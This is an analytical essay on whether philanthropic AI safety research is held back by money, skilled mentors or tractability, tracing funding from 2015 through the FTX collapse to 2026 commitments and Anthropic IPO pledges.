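# Whether AI safety research is limited by funding or by talent and tractability

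## What it means for a research field to be short of money, people or ideas

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. One part deals with the risk of catastrophe if very capable systems act against the wishes of the people who run them, or if someone uses them to kill or subjugate others on a large scale. Researchers in this part work on alignment (getting a system to do what its developers and users intend), ways to control a system if alignment fails, and tests for dangerous abilities. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* points out that this work requires money for staff, computing power, equipment and offices.

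AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do a large share of AI safety research in-house and pay for it themselves. Governments run institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The rest happens in universities and in nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which depend heavily on philanthropy. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published around September 2026, Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year to technical safety, security and the training of newcomers.

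People who fund and run AI safety research have said for a decade that a lack of money is not what holds it back, usually arguing that good work can find funding but too few people are able to do or supervise it. *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spread the phrase "talent gap" for a cause that needs suitable people more than donations. MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations cannot grow because they have too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones. MATS has an interest in this conclusion because the junior researchers it trains need jobs.

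### Three claims under one name

"Talent, not money" can mean at least three things. It can mean that so few people have the right skills that no normal salary would attract many more. It can mean that the next project would achieve little, even with good staff. Or it can mean that there is plenty of money, but nobody can direct it to good uses fast enough.

In 2015, 80,000 Hours said that the skills needed for AI safety research took many years to gain and few people wanted to gain them, so higher salaries would not help much. It also said that some other funders doubted anyone could make progress on the problem at all. A newer claim is that the money moves too slowly. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving staff member in May 2026, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years.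 According to the post, most of that money is waiting on a tiny number of grantmakers, who find, judge and recommend grants. It says that having one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars sit in an account for another year.

Where a donor should give depends on which of the three claims they accept. Someone who thinks the research cannot succeed should give to another cause. Someone who thinks the field lacks people should pay for training or better salaries. But if large funders have money and have left good projects waiting, a donor who can judge projects without help may do a great deal of good by giving now. Evidence for one claim can also count against another. Coefficient Giving's statement that there are more promising projects than people to work on them supports the claim that people are scarce, and contradicts the claim that the next project is worth little.

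### The marginal test

A research field is short of money, people or ideas when a little more of that input would raise its output, while more of the other inputs alone would not. That input is the field's binding constraint. How much a field has already received is not enough to identify the constraint.

Suppose a field has five mentors, experienced researchers who supervise newcomers and judge their work. Each mentor earns $400,000 a year and can supervise four juniors, who earn $200,000 each. The mentors cost $2 million and 20 juniors cost $4 million, so the field can use $6 million a year. If it receives $10 million, $4 million goes unspent. Another $1 million would also go unspent, because the number of mentors is the binding constraint.

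If the same field has $5 million, $3 million remains after the mentors are paid. That is enough for 15 juniors and leaves five supervised places empty, which another $1 million would fill. Money is now the binding constraint. A sixth mentor would not help with supervision, because a volunteer would have no juniors to take on and one on the usual salary would use up the pay of two juniors.

The two cases have the same mentors and salaries and differ only in budget. "AI safety is not funding-constrained" therefore means little without a date, and the record of past grants is a poor guide to what more money would achieve. With a budget of $10 million, the field can spend only $6 million, which employs 25 researchers at $240,000 each. The marginal dollar (the next one) buys nothing, even though that average may look like an excellent bargain.

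80,000 Hours used the same comparison in its 2015 article. It counted a cause as short of a type of worker if adding one whose salary was already covered would achieve much more than adding the salary as cash. In the rich field, a sixth mentor opens four places, while $400,000 in cash opens none. In the poor field, the cash pays for two more juniors, but adding a mentor doesn't fund any.

In practice, a mentor who took on a fifth junior would supervise everyone somewhat less well, so the $4 million left idle in the model would still buy something, but much less per dollar than the first $6 million.

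### Would higher pay end the shortage?

So far the example has kept a mentor's salary at $400,000. Suppose a salary of $1 million would bring a sixth mentor out of an AI company. With four juniors, the new team would cost $1.8 million, which the idle $4 million would cover with $2.2 million left over. Part of the apparent shortage of mentors was therefore due to the $400,000 salary.

Vipul Naik objected to the idea of a "talent-constrained" organisation. According to a summary of his essay on the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts, such organisations may just not be paying enough, though there are considerations on the other side. If an employer would give up a large donation to get a star researcher, it is natural to ask why it does not offer the researcher that money.

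*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* puts the objection in terms of labour economics. (EA is effective altruism, the movement from which much of the field's early money and staff came.) The essay calls an organisation "talent constrained" only if it cannot get the people it needs despite offering competitive pay. An organisation that pays badly should first consider paying more. One that already pays well should put more into recruiting, and if it has no money for that, it is constrained by funding. The essay also argues that low pay deters experienced people, whom the field needs as mentors, more than it deters juniors, because experienced people have better-paid alternatives and are more likely to have children and a mortgage. A sector that pays like a charity should therefore expect many good juniors and few seniors, which is roughly what AI safety organisations report.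 The essay had little data on how these organisations' pay compared with the market, and proposed a survey to collect it.

People still make this complaint. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* draws on interviews with senior people in AI assurance (the checking of AI systems), who said that organisations do not offer what exceptional mid-career people reasonably want: funding for at least two years, a role that will impress later employers, and pay comparable to what they could earn elsewhere. A funder could provide much of this through longer and larger grants. Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it supports to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for top people, in effect accepting at least part of Naik's point.

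There are three replies of unequal strength, and the most concrete is pay equity. A team that hires one mentor at $1 million while paying five others $400,000 for the same job will soon anger those five. In a 2017 survey of leaders of effective altruism organisations, which the labour-market essay cites, about a third raised the concern that paying a new hire more would force them to raise everyone else's salary. 80,000 Hours calculated in 2018 that if an employer with ten equally paid staff raises everyone's pay by 10% to attract an eleventh, the eleventh in effect costs about twice the old salary.

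In the mentor example, raising the five existing mentors' pay to $1 million each costs $3 million, and hiring a sixth at the same pay costs another $1 million. This uses up the idle $4 million and leaves nothing for the new mentor's juniors.

| Budget and pay rule | Mentors | Juniors | Idle money | What another $1 million adds at those salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million, mentors at $400,000 | 5 | 15 | none | 5 juniors |
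| $10 million, mentors at $400,000 | 5 | 20 | $4 million | nothing |
| $10 million, sixth mentor alone at $1 million | 6 | 24 | $2.2 million | nothing, unless a seventh mentor will come |
| $10 million, all six mentors at $1 million | 6 | 20 | none | 4 juniors |

In the bottom row, equal pay at the higher rate turns a field with surplus money into one that is short of money again. Pay equity is therefore a good explanation of why an organisation with cash in the bank does not bid for stars, but a weak defence of the claim that money cannot help, because the field could still add a sixth mentor if it had the $4 million that this costs.

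The weakest of the three replies is about motivation. 80,000 Hours noted that people who care little about money will not respond much to higher pay, and that high salaries can attract people who want the job for the wrong reasons. One respondent to the 2017 survey held that the most suitable candidates are also the most altruistic. But *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* cites the experience of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that some people need much higher pay than others who believe in the mission just as strongly. A commenter on the essay added that low salaries may select for both dedication and lower performance.

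The remaining reply, and the hardest for Naik's objection to meet, is that some skills take years to develop. A higher salary can draw an existing mentor from another employer within a year, but it cannot give a new person eight years of research experience in that time. Even when suitable people exist, hiring and training them is slow. GiveWell's *We can’t (simply) buy capacity*, written in 2013 when the group had the money to hire and was trying to, put the time from starting a search to a new person's first day at six to twelve months or more. Senior staff then had to train the newcomer and check the work, so hiring often lowered capacity before raising it. In the mentor example, if two of the five mentors each spend half their time for a year finding and training a sixth, the field can supervise 16 juniors that year instead of 20. If the hire works out, it can supervise 24 afterwards.

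GiveWell also said that money buys capacity with little trouble when the employer can define the work and what counts as doing it well, and when the work resembles jobs done elsewhere, so that a CV is informative. Bookkeeping and simple web development met both conditions, and GiveWell hired contractors for them, but its own research met neither. Much AI safety research, especially choosing what to study, looks more like GiveWell's research than like bookkeeping.

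### Absorptive capacity and tractability

Delays like these are why people speak of a field's absorptive capacity, which is how much extra money, or how many extra people, it can take in over a given time without each addition becoming much less valuable. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need calendar time to expand, hire and plan, so resources they receive now are worth more than resources that arrive in two years. A field that could not use $4 million this year might have been able to use it easily if its organisations had known two years ago that the money was coming.

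Absorptive capacity also depends on the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar a funder will accept. In global health, for example, GiveWell expected in 2021 to raise at least $500 million and decided to hold back $110 million of it because it wanted opportunities that met its criteria. Devex's *GiveWell’s move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* (2021) quotes Joe Huston, managing director of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, as replying that GiveWell was thinking too small and undervaluing what money could do immediately. Cash transfers could have absorbed the whole sum. The two sides disagreed about the bar, and a claim that AI safety "cannot absorb" more money can likewise rest on a disputed bar. In a comment on the grantmaker post, a Coefficient Giving staff member said one reason good groups still have funding gaps is that they could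 do some good with the money, but not enough per dollar to meet the bar.

Tractability is a separate matter: how much progress on a problem an added unit of resources produces. A field could have mentors, money and quick grantmakers and still have low tractability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* measures it as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. It suggests that doubling might remove 10 to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but solve only another 1% of the problem where progress is slow.

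If tractability is measured by the share of a problem that each doubling of a field's resources solves, it can stay the same while each dollar achieves less. Doubling a field that spends $6 million a year costs $6 million, while doubling one that spends $1 billion costs $1 billion. If each doubling solves 1% of the problem, a dollar in the larger field achieves less than a hundredth of what it does in the smaller one. A field can therefore reach the point where the next project achieves little simply because it has grown, even if nobody has found the problem to be harder than people thought. The measure also doesn't account for how quickly a field can grow. Doubling the number of researchers over ten years might bring substantial progress in a field that could not train that many in two.

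### From "talent" to particular skills

In 2018 80,000 Hours published a list of nine misconceptions about its phrase "talent gap", which it thought was causing confusion, partly through its own fault. The most important correction was that problem areas lack people with particular skills and are rarely short of talent in general. 80,000 Hours said that work on AI needed four kinds of people: machine-learning researchers who understood the long-term risks, above all those able to open up a new line of work; people who could run the operations of a small nonprofit; researchers who could clarify poorly framed strategic questions; and people with the expertise and standing for influential government posts. Narrower profiles are harder to fill, and a gifted chemist, for example, would fit none of these, so a reported talent gap may be evidence that most talented people cannot easily help.

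A shortage therefore does not make jobs easy to get. 80,000 Hours estimated that a typical hiring process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire as usual would turn most of them away. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many research fellowships in the field still accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from the author's unpublished research, even though 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish such programmes in 2026. In the mentor example, a thousand juniors could apply for the 20 places and the field would be just as short of mentors.

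According to the list, a field can also be short of both money and skills, or of neither. An organisation can lack both if its plan scales well but needs many expensive specialists who are hard to find. Several organisations in a 2018 survey said they were short of neither; they may instead lack management time, coordination or a good enough plan. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 2015 article, later took a similar view. According to *Constraints on effective altruism*, he came to see the main limits as specialist skills and the organisational capacity to train people, rather than talent or funding in general.

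In surveys in 2017 and 2018, the median leader of an effective altruism organisation would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. People often quoted these figures as proof of a talent gap. The companion post *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, also by 80,000 Hours, explains why the same organisations were hiring slowly. The leaders were valuing people they had already found, trained and come to trust. The next hire could be worth much less, because the organisation would have to do all of that again and the match might be bad.

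### One organisation or the whole field, this year or in ten

A field can face a different constraint from the organisations in it. Effective Altruism Concepts illustrates "more talent constrained" and "more funding constrained" with two organisations of ten staff each. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has under $1 million and has turned away several suitable applicants because it could not afford them. If both are in the same field and B's applicants would not suit A, the field has money and able people but lacks someone to move some of A's money to B. Both directors would describe their own position correctly, but a survey that averaged their answers would miss this problem.

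An organization can solve its own shortage without easing the field's. If one nonprofit offers $1 million and hires a mentor away from another, the field still has five mentors. Higher pay eases the field's shortage only when it attracts someone who would otherwise have worked on something else, or keeps someone who would have left. Mentors hired from an AI company's safety team are a harder case. They were already doing safety research, so the gain depends on how much more useful they are outside the company.

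A research field can need more people and still have too many applicants. According to a comment on the 2018 companion post, organisations would take almost everyone who could lead a research group or work without much supervision, but had more able applicants for junior roles than they could manage. Similarly, a reply in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* in 2026 says that generalist grantmaking roles often suit people straight out of university, but that the team can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers.

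The answer also depends on the period considered. 80,000 Hours observed that organisations tend to report what will hold them back over the next year or so, whereas someone choosing which skills to acquire should care about the next 5 to 20 years. It also observed that within a couple of years some hard-to-fill posts were attracting more good applicants than employers could tell apart. In the mentor example, if two of the 20 juniors learn to supervise within five years and replacements take their places, the field will have seven mentors and room for 28 juniors. At the same salaries, it could then use $8.4 million of the $10 million. Within one year, money can ease the shortage of mentors only by bidding for people who already have the skill, but over ten years the shortage depends largely on how many juniors someone paid to train.

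The sooner one expects AI to transform the world, the less weight the longer view deserves. Coefficient Giving thinks this may happen within the next few years, but that most of its work is worth doing even if it takes longer. A funder planning for three years cannot count on today's junior researchers becoming mentors in time, so it has to look to experienced people who are now doing other work.

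## What happened when the money grew and shrank, 2015 to early 2025

Between 2015 and early 2025, philanthropic money for AI safety research rose several-fold, dropped within a few weeks in late 2022, and then stayed scarce for about two years. If money was never the constraint, these swings should have had little effect on the field, so the decade offers a rough test. However, much of the evidence concerns effective altruism as a whole, which funded several causes besides AI safety.

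### The forecast of 2015

When Benjamin Todd wrote about talent gaps for 80,000 Hours in 2015, his evidence on AI safety came mostly from funders. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it judged enough to cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had won large academic grants, but Todd thought they might not find enough talented people to fill the posts. He also knew of billionaires who wanted to fund safety research but thought there were too few people to do it.

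Open Philanthropy's $1 million is the best of this evidence because it concerns the value of additional funding. Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars behind it, but after reviewing the proposals that $10 million had left unfunded, it gave only $1 million more. However, it was choosing among proposals that people had already written, so it could not see who might have entered the field if they had expected such grants to continue for ten years.

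Todd predicted that the imbalance would grow over the next two to five years because he expected two sources of money to grow even if no one new joined the movement. Many members were "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate, and most had just started their careers. He expected their donations to rise about tenfold in a couple of years. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion but was granting only tens of millions a year. At a 5% return, $8 billion earns $400 million a year, so the fund would keep growing until its grants passed that figure. Todd saw nothing comparable that would increase the supply of people.

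In a footnote, Todd gave a reason the shortage might last. Donors find it hard to tell from day to day whether someone working on a vaguely defined problem is making progress, so they prefer researchers they trust who share their aims. Once they have funded all of those, they must either pay much more to keep everyone else on track or stop funding work that is hard to monitor. Donors don't have this problem with malaria nets, which they can count. If Todd was right about the cause, the shortage should ease as AI safety research becomes easier to check.

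### What leaders said a colleague was worth

80,000 Hours then tried to estimate the shortage in money. It surveyed 16 organisations in August 2016, as reported in its *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), and then ran two larger surveys. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) surveyed 38 people, mostly leaders of effective altruism organisations, and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) surveyed 37. Both asked respondents to imagine that a typical recent hire would be unavailable to them or anyone else for three years, and to say how much money would make up for the loss. Between 23 and 27 people answered this question.

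| Value of a recent hire for three years | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior, mean | $1.2 million | $1.05 million |
| Senior, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Senior, mean | $7.6 million | $7.4 million |

A few very high answers account for the gap between medians and means. Dropping one answer from the 2017 results cuts the senior mean from $7.6 million to $3.6 million. In 2018, a third of respondents named $10 million or more for a senior hire, while a tenth named $380,000 or less. The senior median tripled in a year while the mean fell slightly, so neither is a precise measure.

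Few of these people worked on AI safety. The 2018 sample included one person each from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, as well as staff of animal charities, movement-building groups and Open Philanthropy. But one question was about how much Open Philanthropy should pay to gain one more person able to get a technical safety job at DeepMind, OpenAI or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million.

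Leaders put a higher value on money when answering another, less often quoted question. In 2017, 18 of them estimated how much more good their organisations would do over three years with twice the funding, and with twice as many applicants of the same quality. The median answers were 28% for funding and 40% for applicants. The leaders expected more from extra applicants than from extra money, but the gap was far smaller than the $3 million figure for a colleague suggests.

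### Why they did not hire faster

In 2018, the median estimate of a senior colleague's value to an organisation was $1 million a year. Yet these organisations grew slowly and rejected applicants who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours first attributed this to the cost of finding and training a replacement, but one commenter on *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on* thought "talent constrained" was the wrong term for organisations that could not use the able applicants they already had.

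80,000 Hours went further in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), concluding that mistakes were probably inflating the figures. Most respondents had apparently thought about their answers for only a couple of minutes. Losing a colleague is also much easier to picture than everything one might do with a few million dollars, or with the management time the loss would free.

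The 2019 post also showed how an organisation could value one hire highly and sensibly reject the next. Suppose that each hire takes up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. Someone who produces $150,000 of value leaves a gain of $50,000, but someone who produces two-thirds as much leaves nothing and isn't worth hiring. Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment round fits this pattern. *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs, but the foundation gave trials to about 12 and hired five. Todd thought it had enough promising people but too few who could do the research without a lot of training.

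Another explanation weakens the surveys more as evidence about money. An organisation that can raise whatever it needs has little use for an extra donation, so it will name a huge sum for almost any competent colleague. Its answer reflects how easily it raises money, and a poorer organisation with equally good staff would name much less. 80,000 Hours advised donors and job seekers not to rely on the figures. It also had a stake in such estimates, because the *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* used similar ones to value the career changes it had brought about. Those estimates valued moving someone into a senior post one to three years early at over $1 million in donations.

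Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 25 leaders better questions in 2024. In its *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, leaders valued filling a post, rather than leaving it empty, at a mean of about $272,000 for a junior hire and $1.45 million for a senior one. They valued getting their first-choice candidate instead of their second at about $89,000 and $455,000 respectively. These figures are far below the earlier means, and part of the fall must come from the wording, because leaders no longer had to imagine a colleague leaving the whole field for three years. But money was also scarcer in 2024, which should lower the price that organisations put on people, and the surveys cannot separate the two effects.

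### The overhang of 2021

Todd returned to his forecast in a 2021 article for 80,000 Hours. He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, up from roughly $10 billion in 2015. About $39 billion of it belonged to Good Ventures and the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded after 2015. Todd also estimated that the movement had about 7,400 active members and that membership had grown by 10 to 20% a year between 2018 and 2020. The movement was giving away about $420 million a year, or about 1% of the committed money.

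A funding overhang exists when money has grown faster than the people and projects able to use it. Todd illustrated this with numbers he called "semi-made-up". He assumed donors would employ 30% of the people in the movement at $100,000 each and could spend about 2% of their capital a year indefinitely.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Yearly income from it | $200 million | $1 billion |
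| People in the movement | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them | $75 million | $225 million |
| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million |

The result depends heavily on the assumed cost per person. At $300,000, which would have to cover computing power and managers as well as pay, the 2021 overhang falls to $325 million and the 2015 overhang becomes a $25 million shortfall. The calculation also assumes that donors could employ only members of the movement. Todd acknowledged that donors could fund outside academics or invest the money for later, and thought the real loss would be projects that needed people who shared the movement's outlook.

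Spending and staff grew at similar rates, and committed wealth grew faster than both. By Todd's estimate, spending rose about 2.6-fold between 2015 and 2020, while the best-known organisations roughly doubled their staff. The gap between wealth and spending was partly due to a decision by Open Philanthropy, which raised its grants from about $30 million a year to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017, then held them level for several years while it reviewed its progress and built up its own team. Todd expected the surplus of committed money to increase the need for people who could evaluate grants, run big projects and think of good ways to spend large sums.

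He also warned that much of the wealth was on paper. He wrote that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value if the market crashed or a competitor displaced it.

### The Future Fund

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, began spending heavily in February 2022, when the FTX Foundation launched its Future Fund for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to *Future Fund*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion. The upper figure was more than twice Todd's estimate of the whole movement's previous annual giving.

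The FTX Future Fund tried to avoid the shortage of grantmakers by recruiting many part-time ones. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* offered them budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars to spend over about six months, starting with a group of 21. By April the fund had more than a hundred part-time grantmakers. When one of them recommended a grant, the fund checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually gave an answer within 72 hours. It also held a three-week open call, which drew over 1,700 applications.

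By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, though the encyclopaedia entry gives a total of around $100 million. Work on AI received 76 of the 262, worth $20 million, and part-time grantmakers had chosen 60 of those. The fund accepted about 4% of applications to its open call, which led to 69 grants worth $27 million.

These numbers are good evidence that there were projects for more money to fund. People proposed projects within weeks, and dozens of part-time grantmakers knew of others. But over half of the money, about $73 million, went to 25 projects that the fund's own staff had picked, and the staff thought that the best of those would mostly have found money elsewhere. Some of the new money therefore replaced other donors' money. The 4% acceptance rate is hard to interpret, since the fund may have rejected the other applications because they were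 poor or because it lacked the time to examine them properly.

It had become much easier for a newcomer with a small project to get funding. Someone who knew a part-time grantmaker could get an answer in three days, without the lengthy comparison against other uses of the money that a foundation would normally make. Of the 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000. Open Philanthropy's bar for funding must also have been lower than it could sustain without FTX, because it had to raise that bar as soon as FTX was gone.

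### The collapse

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund closed. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, described the rage, self-hatred and scramble for answers that followed. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future, which included AI safety, and told many applicants to expect to wait about a month. When it resumed, it approved a smaller share of proposals and sometimes gave less to those it approved. Its reasons included the loss of FTX's money, a fall in Meta's share price that had shrunk Moskovitz's fortune, and growth in the number of people seeking grants.

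People who had left a job or a degree for a grant, or because they expected to get one easily, had the most to lose. Open Philanthropy promised to honour its existing commitments and to consider FTX grantees whose work fell within its areas, but it would judge them alongside everyone else while raising its bar for funding. Some grantees also feared that the bankruptcy would force them to return money they had already received. The number of people who had changed careers because of the Future Fund is unknown.

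A shock like this can do harm even after the money returns. If the budget of the field with five mentors, described earlier, falls from $10 million to $5 million, the field can still pay its mentors but must let five of its 20 juniors go. If one of those five would have become a mentor, the field will also have four fewer supervised places a few years later. Experienced people with mortgages may also ask for a longer commitment next time, which makes them more expensive to recruit. Funding that lasts only nine months is worth less to a field than the same sum spread over five years, even if the field could have used all of it.

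### The shortage of 2023 and 2024

In mid-2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to individuals and new projects, was keen to hear from people who wanted to train for technical AI safety research. In 2023 it told donors that it was short of money and had raised its bar for grants. A fund asking for donations has an obvious reason to say it is short of money, but this one was also rejecting applications of a kind it had recently accepted.

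Good Ventures caused a different kind of shortage in 2024, when it decided to stop funding some areas. These included research on whether digital minds could have moral status, and support for the rationality community, a mostly online movement from which many early AI safety researchers came. Good Ventures still had billions of dollars, but its owners had narrowed what they wanted to fund. Groups in those areas lost their largest donor, and a surplus elsewhere in the field did not help them.

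A 2024 Rethink Priorities survey asked leaders of organisations how much more money they could use. They imagined a large new donor who would keep adding to a one-year grant until the next dollar achieved less than half as much as their spending at the time. The median answer was $5 million, and the total was $86 million. Most of the organisations built up the effective altruism movement and did no AI safety research, and their leaders had strong reasons to be optimistic about their own plans. Still, this question is better than asking leaders to put a price on a colleague, because it specifies how far the value of an extra dollar may fall before an organisation counts as fully funded.

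Around January 2025 Todd himself argued that good AI safety projects were going unfunded. His argument rested largely on the field's dependence on Good Ventures. A project that Good Ventures would not support had to compete for the much smaller sums that other donors gave, so it faced a higher bar than an equally good project that Good Ventures would support. Todd had recently seen such applications while helping another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, choose its grants.

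He may still have been right in 2015, because the constraint can change when cash becomes scarce. It had changed once before. In his 2020 conversation with Koehler and colleagues, he recalled that staff at 80,000 Hours earned about £15,000 a year when it started, so $100,000 would have paid four of them. Money was then the obvious constraint on the whole movement. By 2020 he thought anyone good enough at technical safety research could usually find a paid job.

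### How far the test can be trusted

The constraint changed with the amount of money available. Funders with plenty of money complained about a lack of people or built up their own capacity, and once the money was gone they turned away work they would have supported a year earlier. This counts against the claim that AI safety research can never be short of money.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, and in the following year far more people wanted to work on AI safety. A field can become short of money because its budget falls or because it gains people who could use a larger one. In the mentor example, a budget of $10 million is more than five mentors can use, but nine could use $10.8 million. After 2022, the field's budget fell and it gained people who could use more money, and Open Philanthropy named both changes among its reasons for raising its bar.

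Almost all the evidence also concerns inputs: how much donors gave, how many people applied, and how strict funders' standards were. Nobody measured how much useful research the field produced before and after each change. The projects that lost out in 2023 may have been the ones that would have achieved least, in which case the cut did less harm than the complaints suggest. They may just as well have included newcomers whose value would have shown only after several years. Research started with 2022 funding would often have been published during the shortage, so even a careful count of papers by year would be hard to interpret.

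The Future Fund gave some of the people it invited their own grantmaking budgets and let others only recommend grants, with some of them assigned partly at random. It planned to review the results after September 2022, but FTX collapsed that November. The review would have compared two ways of giving money away, which wouldn't have shown whether funding limits safety research. One reader of the fund's June update had suggested a more relevant comparison between what funded and rejected applicants had achieved a few years later.

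## How much money there is now, and which work it does not reach

The funding shortage of 2023 and 2024 is over for work that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, likes. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit $1 billion or more in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

In November 2026, news reports gave far larger figures, over $100 billion, for what the founders and staff of Anthropic may give away. Such figures mix money at different stages. Granted money has reached the people who will spend it. Committed money is money a funder has promised to a particular recipient, often over several years. Pledged money is wealth its owner has promised to give away, usually without naming a recipient. Expected money is a forecast. A research group can hire people on the basis of a grant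 or a commitment, but not on the basis of a rich person's general pledge to give money away.

Coefficient Giving's totals are commitments, including more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The Resolution grant is nearly as large as the 2024 total, and the two grants together make up over a fifth of $1 billion. If Coefficient Giving counts such grants in full when it approves them, as the word "committed" suggests, its grantees will spend less in 2026 than the total. The growth may not help small applicants much, because Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones.

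### The other funders

The other philanthropic funders of AI safety are much smaller, but two are growing fast. The 2026 figures are rough, so the last column gives the basis for each.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million | twice its total for the first half of the year |
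| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | a guess, from its plan to give $1 billion to all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | its own plan, which may include other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | middle of its planned range |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | estimate for a new fund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | estimate |
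| Manifund and BlueDot Impact | $6 million | $10 million | Manifund's first half doubled, plus BlueDot's plan |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from about 70% in 2025 to about 56% in 2026. That fall depends almost entirely on Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. If each gives half of what the table shows, Coefficient Giving's share will still be about 68%. Some of the smaller funders are also less independent than they look. Lightcone Commons, for example, gets part of its initial money from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor.

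### The Anthropic flotation

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. That price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Anthropic sold 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer and kept the proceeds. Existing shareholders sold the other 24 million, worth about $2 billion, so the offering gave potential donors little cash.

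The largest promise comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values this at $112 billion at the offer price. The company's prospectus supports the figure. As Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, it lists about 243 million shares for each co-founder, or 1.7 billion in all, and 80% of those would be worth $113 billion at $83. (The count includes some stock options and, for chief executive Dario Amodei, some shares over which he only holds voting rights.)

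In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that each co-founder was worth about $3.7 billion, which would have made the same pledge worth about $21 billion. Ten months later, the pledge was worth more than five times as much, although the co-founders had not promised any more.

Many Anthropic employees have also promised shares to charity, and the company matches their donations, giving three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each one donated by newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimates that staff have pledged about $23 billion and the company's match could come to about $53 billion, at a share price of about $95.

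Some of this money has already been donated. Staff donated shares in August 2026, and Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that the company then gave about 28 million shares, worth $2 billion, to match them. Staff must have given between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion, depending on how many of them qualified for the higher matching ratio. This is the most certain part of the Anthropic money, but some of it may be in donor-advised funds. Donors who put shares into such a fund give them up permanently and get the tax deduction immediately, but can wait years before recommending a charity.

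Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, and it may give to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or fund efforts to soften AI's effects on jobs. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. The fund could therefore become one of the largest givers in the world and still do very little for outside safety researchers.

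| Source of money | Value at $83 a share | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $113 billion | pledged, with no legal obligation |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | pledged |
| Company match | $46 billion | reserved, but payable only when staff donate |
| Public Benefit Fund | $71 billion | promised to the fund, mostly without recipients |

If none of these overlap, they total about $250 billion, roughly 250 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

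### Why little of it is money for safety research yet

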